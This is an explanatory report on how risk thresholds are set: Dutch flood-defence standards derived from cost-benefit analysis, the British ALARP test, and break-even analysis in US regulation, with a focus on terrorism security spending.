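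Kind used a model based on this work to calculate efficient standards for the whole country in 2050. They ranged from about 1 in 500 a year in the northern Wadden Sea area to 1 in 10,000 or stricter in some other places. The table compares three of his results with what van Dantzig's simple formula would give for the same areas.

| Area | Flood damage in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Efficient standard (Kind) | Simple formula |
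|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Betuwe, between the rivers | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 7,900 |

The last column is based on the cost of making floods ten times rarer, which requires raising the dike by 2.3 ÷ a metres and costs 2.3k ÷ a. At the 5.5% discount rate that the Dutch government prescribed, the best standard is 1 in N, where N is about 42 times the damage divided by that cost. Kind fitted a line to the results of his much more elaborate model and found a multiple of 38. For 73 stretches of dike, *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* reports good agreement between an adapted version of van Dantzig's method and the economic calculations behind the current standards.

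The results changed Dutch policy. Stricter standards were worth their cost in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse, the area around the fast-growing city of Almere, and some areas near Rotterdam. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014) puts the cost of tightening standards only in these regions at €3.7 billion, compared with €11.5 billion for tightening every standard tenfold. The extra work in the other areas would have returned an average of 1% in its first year, below the required 5.5%. In 2012 the responsible minister accepted that only the three regions needed stricter standards, but insisted on a minimum level of protection everywhere.

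New Dutch flood standards took effect on 1 January 2017. According to the Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy relating to flood risk*, nobody behind the dikes should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of drowning in a year, and the standard is stricter where a flood could kill many people or do great economic damage. The law therefore combines limits on individual and societal risk with an economic calculation. The trade outlet Dutch Water Sector reported that the standards for more than 200 sections of dike would range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

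The individual limit matters most where a flood would destroy little property. If a flood would drown 1% of the people in a polder, the chance of a flood there must be below 1 in 1,000 a year to keep each person's annual risk of drowning below 1 in 100,000. If cost-benefit analysis recommended a flood standard of 1 in 500, the individual limit would halve the allowed probability. It would not affect the standard in a rich city where cost-benefit analysis already recommended 1 in 10,000.

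The textbook chapter *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* notes that 1 in 100,000 is ten times looser than the usual Dutch limit for industrial risks, and justifies the difference partly on the grounds that floods are a more "natural" hazard. This tenfold difference, like the British factor of ten for risks to the public, is a judgement about which dangers people should have to put up with, and could not have been calculated from the costs of dikes.

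### Why this works for floods

Nobody has observed 10,000 years of Dutch floods, but about 700 high tides occur each year. Extreme tides are larger versions of these, so records of ordinary tides help to estimate how often extreme ones will occur. At Hook of Holland, the frequencies of high-tide levels from 1888 to 1937 lay very close to a straight line on logarithmic paper. Van Dantzig extended that line to heights nobody had recorded, though he admitted that there was no guarantee it would continue.

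The effect of protection is also unusually clear. Engineers can estimate how much less often floods will occur if a dike is raised by a metre, and how much that will cost. For the national study, researchers divided the dikes into 652 sections and priced 20 possible height increases for each. They estimated damage from more than 600 simulated floods. They also surveyed people living behind the dikes and arrived at a value of a statistical life of €6 million to €7 million for floods, compared with €2.5 million for road accidents. This let them include deaths directly instead of using an arbitrary factor to account for them, as van Dantzig had.

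Even with these data, Kind's 80% confidence intervals typically spanned a factor of five, so a calculated standard of 1 in 2,000 could reasonably lie anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Future flood damage was the largest source of uncertainty. Engineers had also underestimated piping, in which water washes out the sand beneath a dike and causes it to fail. Partly for this reason, estimated flood probabilities were on average two to five times higher than the legal standards implied. If a dangerous technology has no frequent small accidents to learn from, and nobody knows how well its safeguards work, the values of p₀, a and L are all guesses.

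### When is an inefficient risk intolerable?

A risk is inefficiently high if somebody could reduce it for less than the value of the losses avoided, but it may still be tolerable. Along the central Rhine and Meuse, the legal flood protection standard was only 1 in 1,250, while the efficient level was mostly between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000. This was a good reason to raise the dikes, but people could sensibly go on living there during the work. Kind warned that his proposed standard was not a "hard" one, because a dike would fall below it and stay in use for around 20 years while the authorities planned and built an improvement.

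Conversely, leaving a polder very dangerous can be efficient if protection is so expensive that every further precaution costs more than it saves. A ceiling like HSE's guards against this because it applies regardless of what precautions cost.

The B ÷ L rule comes closer to identifying an intolerable risk. If an activity fails the rule even after every worthwhile precaution, it does more harm than good, and there is a strong case for stopping it. Passing is weaker evidence that the risk is tolerable, because the rule compares total benefit with total loss and ignores who gets the benefit and who bears the loss.

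#### Fairness

A flood near Rotterdam and a flood in the Betuwe would do almost the same damage. Yet the efficient standards allow a five times higher chance of flooding in the Betuwe, because the dike around it is longer and costs more to raise. People there could fairly object that they are just as worth protecting.

If costs rise in proportion to each tenfold reduction in risk, giving the Betuwe the Rotterdam standard would cost about €600 million, or €33 million a year at 5.5%. It would avoid about €21 million a year in expected losses. The best argument for an unequal standard is that the remaining €12 million a year could perhaps save more lives elsewhere, but this is convincing only if somebody actually spends the money that way. Under the Dutch compromise, efficient levels of protection can differ between areas, but nobody's risk of drowning may exceed the shared limit.

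Cost-benefit analysis also treats a loss as outweighed if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. For example, Kind assumed that the government would repay 75% of households' flood losses, so people's dislike of ruinous losses added only 8% to the material damage. If the government repaid 50%, the addition would be 41%, which would justify stricter standards. No law obliged the government to repay any particular share, so Kind urged it to accept responsibility for compensation if it used his results, though no payment could compensate people who drowned.

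#### Consent

Most people behind a Dutch dike benefit from the land, pay taxes for the dike and can vote on how high it should be. In the imaginary town, by contrast, the second tank earns its owner $500,000 a year and imposes an expected loss of $100,000 a year on the residents. Society gains $400,000 a year overall, but the residents only lose. The owner could pay each of the 100,000 residents $1 a year, the value of the average resident's added risk. A household next to the fence would need much more, and some residents might refuse at any price. Because the value of a statistical life is an average, it can't show that any particular person has agreed to the risk.

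Regulators can treat consent as a separate condition, as Koessler and colleagues note, or set tighter limits for people who need special protection. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, whose pupils, patients and prisoners have little say in where they spend the day.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley defend cost-benefit analysis as something that citizens of a democracy can accept. Governments already use it, and it can justify much more spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even when it counts only the interests of people alive today. This is a good answer to the objection that such spending requires an unusual moral theory. But the argument is about how much protection to buy, and citizens who agree to pay for more protection haven't thereby agreed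 to let a company create new risks. One country's voters also can't consent for everyone else, and Shulman and Thornley focus on the US government even though the catastrophes they consider would each kill at least five billion people.

#### Spending more than the benefit

The British ALARP test partly answers these objections, because it makes operators spend more on safety than the benefit alone would justify. If a "grossly disproportionate" cost means one more than g times the benefit, the dike formula becomes:

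Best flood probability = kd ÷ (gaL)

With g = 3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the limit for the example polder tightens from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 45,000. The dike then needs another 37 cm of height, which costs €37 million. The same test would support equal protection for the Betuwe, where the cost is about 1.6 times the benefit, which is less than g.

In the formula, g has the same role as the factor that van Dantzig wanted the authorities to choose. One reason to use it is that the estimate of L leaves out important harms, such as deaths or social disruption. If so, g should shrink as the estimate comes to include them, or the regulator will count those harms twice. Another reason is that people who impose a danger on others should do more to prevent it than people who are protecting themselves. On that view, g should stay above 1 even if L includes every harm, and it should be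 higher for the chemical plant than for a dike that residents build for their own protection.

Koessler and colleagues report that critics of ALARP consider it vague and worry that it encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. The critics are right about the vagueness, since an operator needs some value of g to know when to stop spending. Money spent beyond the ordinary test also buys less safety than it could elsewhere. This is a strong objection to a high g when taxpayers pay, but a weaker one when the company causing the danger would otherwise keep the money as profit.

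A higher g still can't guarantee a tolerable result. If each metre of dike in the illustrative polder cost €10 billion, the efficient flood probability would be 1 in 150 a year, and g = 3 would lower it only to 1 in 450. If a flood would drown 1% of residents, each resident's annual chance of drowning would be 1 in 45,000, more than twice the Dutch limit. The residents would need a separate ceiling on individual risk, or help to move.

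A regulator can, however, forbid an inefficient risk by making precautions a condition of permission. The town council could prohibit the second tank until the owner fits the $30,000 valve, even though the tank would be worth having without the valve. The AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments likewise agreed to go ahead only with adequate safeguards, and cost-benefit analysis can help define "adequate". The council would still have to decide whether it may impose the remaining risk on people who receive none of the profit.

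## What does break-even analysis calculate when the probability is unknown?

The town council could make the $30,000 valve a condition because it knew that the second tank would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large release. Suppose nobody knows that chance, because no tank of this design has ever failed. The council does know that a release would cost $10 billion and that the valve would halve the chance of one. The valve repays its cost if the yearly chance of a release without it is at least $30,000 ÷ ($10 billion × 0.5), or 6 in a million. The council doesn't need an exact probability, but it still has to judge whether the chance is above or below 6 in a million.

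In break-even analysis, an analyst who lacks one number in a cost-benefit calculation sets the benefits equal to the costs and solves for the missing number.

### One inequality, three solutions

A safety measure is worth having if the expected loss it avoids is at least as large as its cost:

p × L × R ≥ C

Here p is the yearly probability of an attack or accident without the measure, L is the loss it would cause, R is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C is the measure's yearly cost. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) uses the same four quantities and defines p as the probability of a successful attack, so p should already reflect every other safeguard. An analyst who used the probability of an attempt would credit the new measure with stopping attacks that existing safeguards would have stopped anyway.

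The inequality has three useful solutions:

Break-even probability = C ÷ (L × R)

Critical risk reduction = C ÷ (p × L)

Events the measure must prevent per year = C ÷ L

Suppose a security measure costs $400 million a year and the attack it guards against would cost $20 billion. The last formula gives 0.02, so to break even the measure must cut the yearly probability of an attack by 2 percentage points, which means preventing one attack every 50 years on average. If the yearly probability is 10%, the measure must remove a fifth of the risk. If the probability is only 1%, the measure can't be worth its cost, because even stopping every attack would save an average of $200 million a year. If officials are confident that the measure would stop half of all attacks, the break-even probability is 4%.

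A break-even probability can exceed 100%. If the same measure guarded against attacks costing $200 million each and stopped half of them, the formula would give p = 4. In that case p is the expected number of attacks per year, and the measure would cover its cost only if at least four were expected without it.

The number of events to prevent is the easiest quantity to calculate, because it requires neither p nor R. The US Department of Homeland Security used it for a proposed rule on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers have used to make explosives. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) lists the rule among break-even analyses by American agencies. The department estimated that the rule would cost about $95.5 million a year and that another attack like the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, would cost $1.35 billion. To break even, the rule would therefore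 need to prevent one such attack every 14.1 years.

A break-even result expressed as a percentage can be misread. The US Coast Guard calculated that a rule on identity-card readers, costing $26.5 million a year, would break even if it prevented one average attack, costing about $3.5 billion, every 130.9 years. It described this as lowering the likelihood of an attack by "more than 1 percent each year", which is about right if it means one percentage point. A cut of 1% in the existing risk would cover the rule's cost only if about three such attacks would otherwise happen every four years.

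### Two unknowns give a curve

Often nobody knows either how likely an attack is or how well the measure would work. The inequality then has no single solution. For the $400 million measure, it gives pairs of values:

| Yearly probability of a $20 billion attack | Average time between attacks | Share of attacks the measure must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 200% (impossible) |
| 2% | 50 years | 100% |
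| 4% | 25 years | 50% |
| 10% | 10 years | 20% |
| 20% | 5 years | 10% |

On a graph, these pairs lie on a curve. The measure is worth its cost only above the curve, but the calculation doesn't show which point is closest to the truth. To get a single answer, an analyst has to supply one of the unknowns. Stewart and Mueller estimate how much of the risk a measure removes and solve for the probability. LaTourrette and Willis (2007) take the expected loss from a model built for insurers and solve for the risk reduction in their study of border controls, *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. If L is also uncertain, so is the position of the curve. An attack costing $40 billion, for example, would halve every figure in the last column.

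LaTourrette and Willis also replace p × L with the total expected loss from thousands of possible attacks. The critical risk reduction is the measure's cost divided by that total. If the cost is greater than the total, the critical risk reduction exceeds 100% and the measure cannot pay for itself.

They consider this more informative than counting attacks prevented, at least for measures that don't target one kind of attack. A count doesn't reflect how likely each attack was, and it can miss attackers who change their plans. Suppose the $400 million measure protects airports, where a $20 billion attack has a 10% chance of happening each year, and it stops 30% of those attacks. It avoids $600 million of expected loss a year and looks worthwhile. But if half of the attackers it stops go on to do the same damage at railway stations, it avoids only $300 million, which is less than it costs.

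### A condition, not a finding

A break-even value is a condition a measure must meet to be worth its cost. LaTourrette and Willis stress that it doesn't show whether the measure will meet that condition.

A large possible loss is not enough to justify a precaution. In one of Sunstein's simplified examples, an agency wants to buy airport scanners for $900 million and points out that a single attack could cost far more. The same is true of almost any precaution against a catastrophe, including useless ones. If the scanners cost $900 million a year and an attack would cost $20 billion, they would have to cut the annual probability of an attack by 4.5 percentage points to break even. The agency would need evidence that the probability is at least that high without the scanners and that they would reduce it by that much.

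People can also mistake a low break-even value for evidence that a rule will work, when a badly designed rule could achieve nothing. In 2012 the US Department of Justice issued standards to prevent rape in prisons, at a cost of about $470 million a year. It calculated that the standards would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total. Sunstein thinks the department was right to do the calculation but should have explained why it expected to prevent at least that many cases.

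The choice of units can make a break-even condition look easier to meet than it is. For a rule on wheelchair access to toilets, the Department of Justice calculated that some of the changes would break even if users valued the extra safety, independence and dignity at about $2.20 per visit. Sunstein finds such figures misleading. An employee who makes 600 visits a year would have to value the change at $1,320 a year, which is harder to accept without argument.

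### Official standing in the United States

American agencies use break-even analysis because the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has told them to. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, OMB told agencies to carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis whenever benefits or costs that they couldn't quantify were likely to be important. Agencies had to calculate how small those benefits could be, or how large those costs, before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. A benefit may be impossible to quantify because the probability of catastrophe is unknown. OMB also asked agencies to say which unquantified effects mattered most and why, and left the final weighing to their professional judgement.

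OMB proposed the first changes to Circular A-4 in April 2023 and published a revised version that November, according to Febrizio, Hay and Xie in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An archived White House page, *Regulatory Matters*, lists the 2003 version as "superseded and rescinded". But Robinson reports in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the government has since withdrawn the revision. The White House also lists an April 2025 memorandum on the rescission and reinstatement of Circular A-94, a companion document that OMB had revised along similar lines.

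Despite these changes, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews agencies' rules, still required cost-benefit analysis in November 2026. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains how independent regulatory agencies must comply with Executive Order 12866, the main presidential order on reviewing regulations. Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, summarises an argument by two tax specialists that OIRA should exempt tax and transfer rules from cost-benefit analysis.

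Some agencies may now have more reason to use break-even analysis. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a monetary value on certain health benefits of cleaner air, saying the figures implied too much certainty. It would continue to estimate how much its rules cut emissions, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). An analyst could still divide a rule's cost by the tonnes of pollution it prevents, and ask whether preventing each tonne is worth that much.

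### Sunstein's case for the method

Sunstein ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012 and became the method's best-known defender. He argues that regulators have to decide with or without good numbers, and that using a break-even value makes them explain their decision. In his view, the method works best when they can put bounds on the unknown quantity. If they know that the yearly probability of the $20 billion attack is at least 5% and that the measure would stop at least half of attacks, the measure passes, and they don't need to know whether the probability is 5% or 50%.

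When regulators can't bound a value directly, Sunstein suggests comparing it with one that agencies have already settled. American agencies valued a statistical life at about $9 million when he wrote, so he thinks that figure could serve as an upper bound for a nonfatal injury.

Sunstein tries this approach on a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the costs that the Department of Transportation could measure exceeded the measurable benefits by at least $200 million. The department went ahead anyway, partly because many of the victims were small children and the driver was sometimes a parent. It also mentioned that cameras make parking easier, a convenience that Sunstein proposes is worth at least $30 a car. In his draft, he multiplies $30 by 60,000 cars and gets $180 million, which would nearly close the gap. The correct product is $1.8 million,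 and it would take 6 million cars to reach $180 million. With that many cars, the unmeasured benefits would have to be worth about $33 a car to close a $200 million gap.

That figure is specific enough to dispute. Sunstein notes that a camera would cost about $45 for many cars and that many buyers didn't seem willing to pay for one, though they might value it more after using it. Because the calculation is written down, any reader can also find his mistake, whereas nobody could have checked a statement that the unquantified benefits were "substantial".

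Sometimes neither bounds nor comparisons are available. Sunstein imagines a financial rule that would cost between $300 million and $5 billion and make a financial crisis less likely by an unknown amount. Estimates of what a crisis would cost run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. If we use the highest cost for the rule and the lowest for the crisis, the rule must cut the probability of a crisis by 1 in 30 to break even. Under the opposite assumptions, a cut of 6 in a million is enough, which is more than 5,000 times smaller.

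Critics say that a regulator in this position might as well flip a coin, and Sunstein concedes that the objection has considerable force. He replies that the regulator can at least publish the assumptions under which the rule would be worthwhile, so that others can challenge them and the regulator can revisit them when better evidence appears. This is a good reason to publish a break-even analysis, but it doesn't help the regulator decide now whether to adopt the rule.

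### Farber's doubts

In *Breaking Bad?*, a direct reply to Sunstein, Berkeley law professor Daniel Farber (2014) accepts that it is easier to say whether a risk is above 10% than to say exactly what it is. But agencies turn to break-even analysis when they know too little to make a good estimate, and he doubts that their bounds will be much more reliable than such an estimate. Officials may agree too readily with their colleagues, or notice only the evidence that suits them. They may also approve similar projects for years without an accident and conclude that the danger is negligible. Farber points out that people failed to anticipate terrorists using airliners as weapons or a tsunami causing nuclear meltdowns.

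He is particularly concerned about small chances of very large risks. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that the yearly probability of the $20 billion attack is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 40%. If the measure would stop half of attacks, the break-even probability is 4%. Officials who ask whether the risk is likely to be above 4% will answer no and reject the measure. But the weighted average of the two estimates is (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 4.9%, so the measure is worth its cost.

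Break-even analysis doesn't require this mistake. Sunstein allows agencies to use expected values, and an agency that compared the expected 4.9% with the 4% break-even point would adopt the measure. But officials would have to think of the 40% case and give it a realistic weight, and Farber doubts that they will.

Farber also rejects Sunstein's comparisons between different kinds of value. Sunstein thinks it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter's life as highly as a human one. Farber replies that the $9 million figure comes from the extra pay workers want for slightly riskier jobs, whereas the value of an otter might depend on tourism, ecology and people's wish to prevent suffering. He likens this to comparing the weight of an apple with the colour of an orange. Estimates of catastrophic loss have the same problem, because a value based on workers' pay for small risks is a poor guide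 to what people would give to avoid the collapse of their society.

Another weakness is that break-even analysis encourages analysts to compare a single proposal only with doing nothing. When the prison standards passed their test so easily, several people urged the Department of Justice to adopt stricter ones. The department refused, for reasons that Farber found unconvincing. Passing a break-even test shows that a rule is better than no rule, but a stricter version might be better still. An analyst can avoid this problem by repeating the test for each extra step of protection, much as in the Dutch dike calculations.

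Farber proposes several alternatives, including formal surveys of experts and detailed scenarios that make officials imagine their assumptions failing. He also suggests weighing the best and worst cases against each other. Suppose the yearly probability of attack could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the measure would stop half of attacks. It loses $300 million a year at 1% and gains $600 million at 10%. If officials give the high-risk case a weight of w, the measure is worth buying when:

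600w − 300(1 − w) ≥ 0

This is true when w is at least one third, which is itself a break-even value. The method is an improvement because it makes officials look at the whole range, but somebody still has to choose w.

Expert surveys and scenarios are better used to supplement break-even analysis than to replace it. They help people judge whether a catastrophe is likely enough for a precaution's benefits to equal its costs, which is the threshold that break-even analysis calculates. Farber is right that Sunstein offers no experiments or follow-up studies showing that the method improves decisions. But Farber doesn't offer such evidence for his alternatives either, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

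Other critics doubt that anyone can estimate the effects of some rules. Coates, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, examined six financial rules and concluded that quantified analysis of them could only be "guesstimated", partly because nobody could reliably establish the rules' effects. Sunstein replied in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that break-even analysis can be used when important numbers are missing, and still tests whether a rule would do more good than harm. That works if the missing number is p and there is good evidence about R, but the test can't be completed if nobody knows whether the rule works.

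### From a break-even value to a threshold

Stewart and Mueller leave the last step to the decision-maker, who takes expert advice on how likely an attack is and compares that likelihood with the break-even probability. A break-even value doesn't set a limit on risk until someone makes this comparison.

In the chemical plant example, the second tank would earn $500,000 a year. If the probability of a release is below 6 in a million a year, the valve costs more than it saves. Above 94 in a million, the tank does more harm than good even with the valve. At that threshold, the valve halves the probability to 47 in a million, which multiplied by $10 billion equals the $470,000 left after paying for the valve. Between the two thresholds, the tank is worth having with the valve added.

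If engineers put the probability between 10 and 50 in a million, the council can allow the tank and require the valve without asking for a better estimate. The intolerable-risk threshold for a tank without a valve is 6 in a million, because above that probability the tank shouldn't go ahead unless the owner reduces the risk. If the engineers' range is 1 to 200 in a million, it covers all three possibilities, and the council needs a rule for doubtful cases. It could make the owner prove that the tank is safe enough, or make its own inspectors prove that it isn't. Sunstein rejects a general presumption against regulating when the possible benefits are very large, and compares regulation in those cases to buying insurance. Farber would look to elected officials and existing laws for a tiebreaker, such as the margin of safety that the US Clean Air Act requires in air-quality standards.

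The lower line also depends on the price of the valve. If the price fell to $3,000 a year, the line would drop from 6 in a million to 0.6 in a million, although the tank would be no more dangerous than before.

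## How was break-even analysis used on terrorism, and what did it find?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials had to buy security without knowing how likely another attack was. They usually knew roughly what a measure would cost, and they could estimate what an attack might destroy. Those two estimates are enough for a break-even analysis, and researchers applied the method to costs as small as a $30,000 barrier outside a cockpit door and as large as the entire rise in domestic security spending.

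### Passports at the land border

US citizens could once return by land from Canada or Mexico without a passport. In 2004 Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security to plan a more reliable way to check who was entering the country. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the State Department proposed requiring citizens to carry a passport, a new passport card or a "trusted traveller" card. Industrial Economics, a consulting firm, estimated that CBP's preferred version would cost $360 million a year, including the price of the documents, the value of trips people would no longer make, and government spending on equipment and inspections. The firm then paid LaTourrette and Willis, of the RAND Corporation, to work out how much of the country's terrorism risk the rule would have to remove for its benefits to match its cost.

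For the expected loss, LaTourrette and Willis used a model that Risk Management Solutions, a partner in their research centre, had built for insurers. The model works in four steps:

1. Experts meet twice a year to judge the chance of an attack in the next year, the chance that it would succeed, and the chance that others would follow.
2. The company divides that probability among cities, types of target and 37 kinds of attack, from truck bombs to nuclear devices. Attacks that demand more skill, labour, time or money get a lower probability. Ten cities get 89% of the total.
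3. For each combination of attack and target, physical models estimate the deaths, injuries and property damage on a weekday afternoon, when most buildings are full.
4. The model multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results for thousands of combinations.

The standard estimate was 450 deaths a year, more than 8,000 injuries, and $1.3 billion of damage to property and business. At $3 million per death, the deaths add $1.35 billion, and a small allowance for injuries brings the expected loss to $2.7 billion a year. The rule costs $360 million a year, so it breaks even if it removes 13% of the risk ($360 million ÷ $2.7 billion). At $6 million per death, with a fuller value for lasting disability, the expected loss is $5.2 billion a year and the rule breaks even if it removes 7% of the risk.

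Nobody knew how accurate the experts' view of the threat was, so LaTourrette and Willis repeated the calculation with half and then twice the risk.

| How deaths and injuries are valued | Half the risk | Standard risk | Double the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost work only | $1.0bn, 35% | $2.1bn, 17% | $4.2bn, 8.7% |
| $3 million per death, low value for injuries | $1.4bn, 26% | $2.7bn, 13% | $5.5bn, 6.6% |
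| $6 million per death, high value for injuries | $2.6bn, 14% | $5.2bn, 6.9% | $10bn, 3.5% |

Each cell gives the expected yearly loss and the critical risk reduction. The top row leaves out pain and the value people place on staying alive, so LaTourrette and Willis treat it as a lower bound on the loss. They emphasised the other two rows when they published the study in a journal in 2008.

Even the standard estimate looks high compared with the historical record. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, who studies the reliability of infrastructure, wrote the aviation study that supplied the break-even inequality. Their 2014 paper, *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, counts 3,292 deaths from terrorism in the United States from 1970 to 2012, or about 77 a year. The insurers' figure is almost six times as high, although it includes only people at work. If the expected loss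 were a sixth of the standard estimate, the border rule would have to remove roughly 40% to 80% of the risk to break even. But the historical average is a shaky guide too, because 2,982 of those deaths came in 2001, and such a year could come more often than once in 43 years or much less often.

### What the border study left out

The insurers' model covers the losses that commercial policies normally cover. It therefore leaves out:

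- indirect economic losses, such as sales that fall because customers are afraid
- government buildings and government employees
- homes and other non-commercial property
- deaths and injuries among people who aren't at work, including shoppers, air passengers, hotel guests and schoolchildren
- psychological injuries
- legal liability.

Adding these would raise the expected loss and make the rule easier to justify. If they doubled the expected loss, the critical risk reduction would fall to between 3.5% and 6.6%, the same range as when the threat doubles. LaTourrette and Willis also left out possible benefits other than security, such as faster crossings and less smuggling. They left out possible costs too, since trade with Canada and Mexico might suffer if fewer people crossed the border.

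It is harder to tell whether checking documents could remove 7% to 13% of the country's terrorism risk, and LaTourrette and Willis didn't estimate this. The rule can't stop attackers who are already in the country or who have valid papers. If such people account for half of the expected loss, the rule has to remove 14% to 26% of the other half. There is some evidence that borders matter. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, report that the chief planner of the 2001 attacks said his greatest difficulty had been getting his team into the United States. But they also report that by 2007 the FBI director was mainly worried about groups formed inside the country.

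### Attackers who choose another target

LaTourrette and Willis also used the simpler method of counting attacks prevented. They took the average loss from 740 nuclear scenarios in the insurers' model, $42 billion, and used a higher cost for the rule, $425 million a year. On those figures, the rule would break even if it prevented one nuclear detonation every 100 years.

They preferred the total risk for a rule this broad, since the count leaves out the ordinary bombings the rule might stop. Counting makes more sense for a measure against one kind of attack, such as the defences against surface-to-air missiles that von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan considered for airliners in 2006. An earlier RAND study, which Stewart and Mueller cite, put the loss from one successful missile attack at more than $15 billion, including a week-long closure of US airspace and a 15% fall in air travel over six months.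 At $15 billion per attack, each $1 billion a year spent on defences would have to prevent one attack every 15 years to break even.

In a 2010 paper, Anthony Barrett considered another narrow measure, which is to make chlorine where people use it instead of trucking it there. This would prevent almost every attack on chlorine trucks, but attackers might choose other targets.

The size of this effect depends on how many attackers switch and how much damage they then do. Suppose a measure stops a share R of the expected loss, a fraction s of the attackers it stops go elsewhere, and their new attacks do a fraction d of the original damage. Then:

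Net risk reduction = R × (1 − s × d)

If document checks stopped attackers responsible for 20% of the expected loss, and half of those attackers found another way to do equal damage, the net reduction would be 10%. The border rule would then pass the break-even test if the country's expected loss were $5.2 billion a year, but fail if it were $2.7 billion.

Using the total risk allows for such switching, but an analyst still has to estimate s and d. Stewart and Mueller doubt that attackers adapt as cleverly as officials fear. They cite the political scientist Michael Kenney, who found in interviews and court records from Britain and Spain militants who planned poorly and were slow to learn. This is good evidence that few of them could defeat an elaborate defence, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't switch targets, since walking into an unguarded shopping centre takes much less skill than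 getting past an airport checkpoint.

### How Homeland Security used the method

The border study was unusual because it put a probability on terrorism. Farrow and Shapiro (2009) pointed out in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* that American agencies routinely did cost-benefit analysis for transport, environmental and safety rules but largely had not done it for security rules. One excuse was that nobody understood the probabilities and consequences well enough. The Department of Homeland Security relied on break-even analysis instead. Jennifer Baxter of Industrial Economics gave a talk on the subject titled "Benefit-Cost Analysis without Estimating Benefits", according to the Belfer Center's *Homeland Security*.

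Farrow and Shapiro criticised the department's analyses for relying on unstated assumptions, and urged it to move towards estimating benefits openly. The department's count for fertiliser sales, for example, assumed that a bomber who couldn't buy fertiliser wouldn't use something else.

Mueller and Stewart went further and accused the department of avoiding probabilities. After an extensive search of its documents, they found one published estimate of how much a measure reduced risk. The documents described the likelihood of an attack only with words such as "imminent" and "persistent". When government auditors asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every container bound for the United States, the department agreed that the study would be useful but said it would burden its resources.

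Some of the department's methods gave perverse results. To rank possible targets, it often scored vulnerability and consequences together out of 80 and the likelihood of attack out of 20, then added the scores. A dam that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80, while a shop that was certain to be attacked, but with modest damage, might score 60. Multiplying the scores would have put the dam's risk at zero. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that most of the department's risk analyses deserved "only low confidence".

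Insurers, by contrast, had to put a price on the risk. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. If an attack would destroy the whole property, that premium would cover the average loss from one attack about every 32,000 years. Mueller and Stewart ask why the department couldn't make similar estimates. One reason is that the premium understates the country's risk, because the government had agreed to share insurers' terrorism losses and a typical insured building is a less likely target than a famous one in New York. But an official could correct for both, and even a rough figure gives critics something to examine.

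Unlike Farrow and Shapiro, specialists at a workshop that RAND and Industrial Economics held for CBP in November 2011 thought full cost-benefit analysis of such rules was "likely neither attainable nor desirable". They wanted break-even analyses to describe more carefully how a rule was supposed to prevent an attack. They also wanted common standards for consulting experts, and trial runs of new rules. A trial at a few border crossings could measure how many false documents inspectors catch, which would test one step in the argument for the rule. Attacks are too rare for a trial to measure how many the rule prevents.

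### The whole increase in homeland security spending

Mueller and Stewart applied break-even analysis to everything the United States had added to its domestic defences since 2001. By 2009 the federal government was spending $50 billion a year more on homeland security and $15 billion more on domestic intelligence, and states and cities were spending another $10 billion. The total of $75 billion a year left out private spending, travellers' time and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

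Nobody had measured what this money achieved, so Mueller and Stewart chose figures that they thought generous. They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public stopped half of all attacks, and that the new spending stopped a further 45%. Only 5% would then succeed. With a loss of $100 million, their high estimate for something like the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010, the break-even number is:

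$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

In Mueller and Stewart's formula, 1,667 is the number of attacks that would succeed each year with neither the old protection nor the new. The old protection stops 833 of them. The new spending has to stop another 750, which at $100 million each come to $75 billion. Those 750 attacks are less than half of 1,667, but stopping them still means stopping about two a day. Mueller and Stewart themselves sometimes write as if the new spending had to stop all 1,667.

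| Attack | Assumed loss | Break-even number of attacks, with no protection | Attacks the $75 billion must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombing | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 5 every 6 years | 3 every 8 years |
| Nuclear device in a port | $1 trillion | 1 every 6 years | 1 every 13 years |
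| Nuclear device in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

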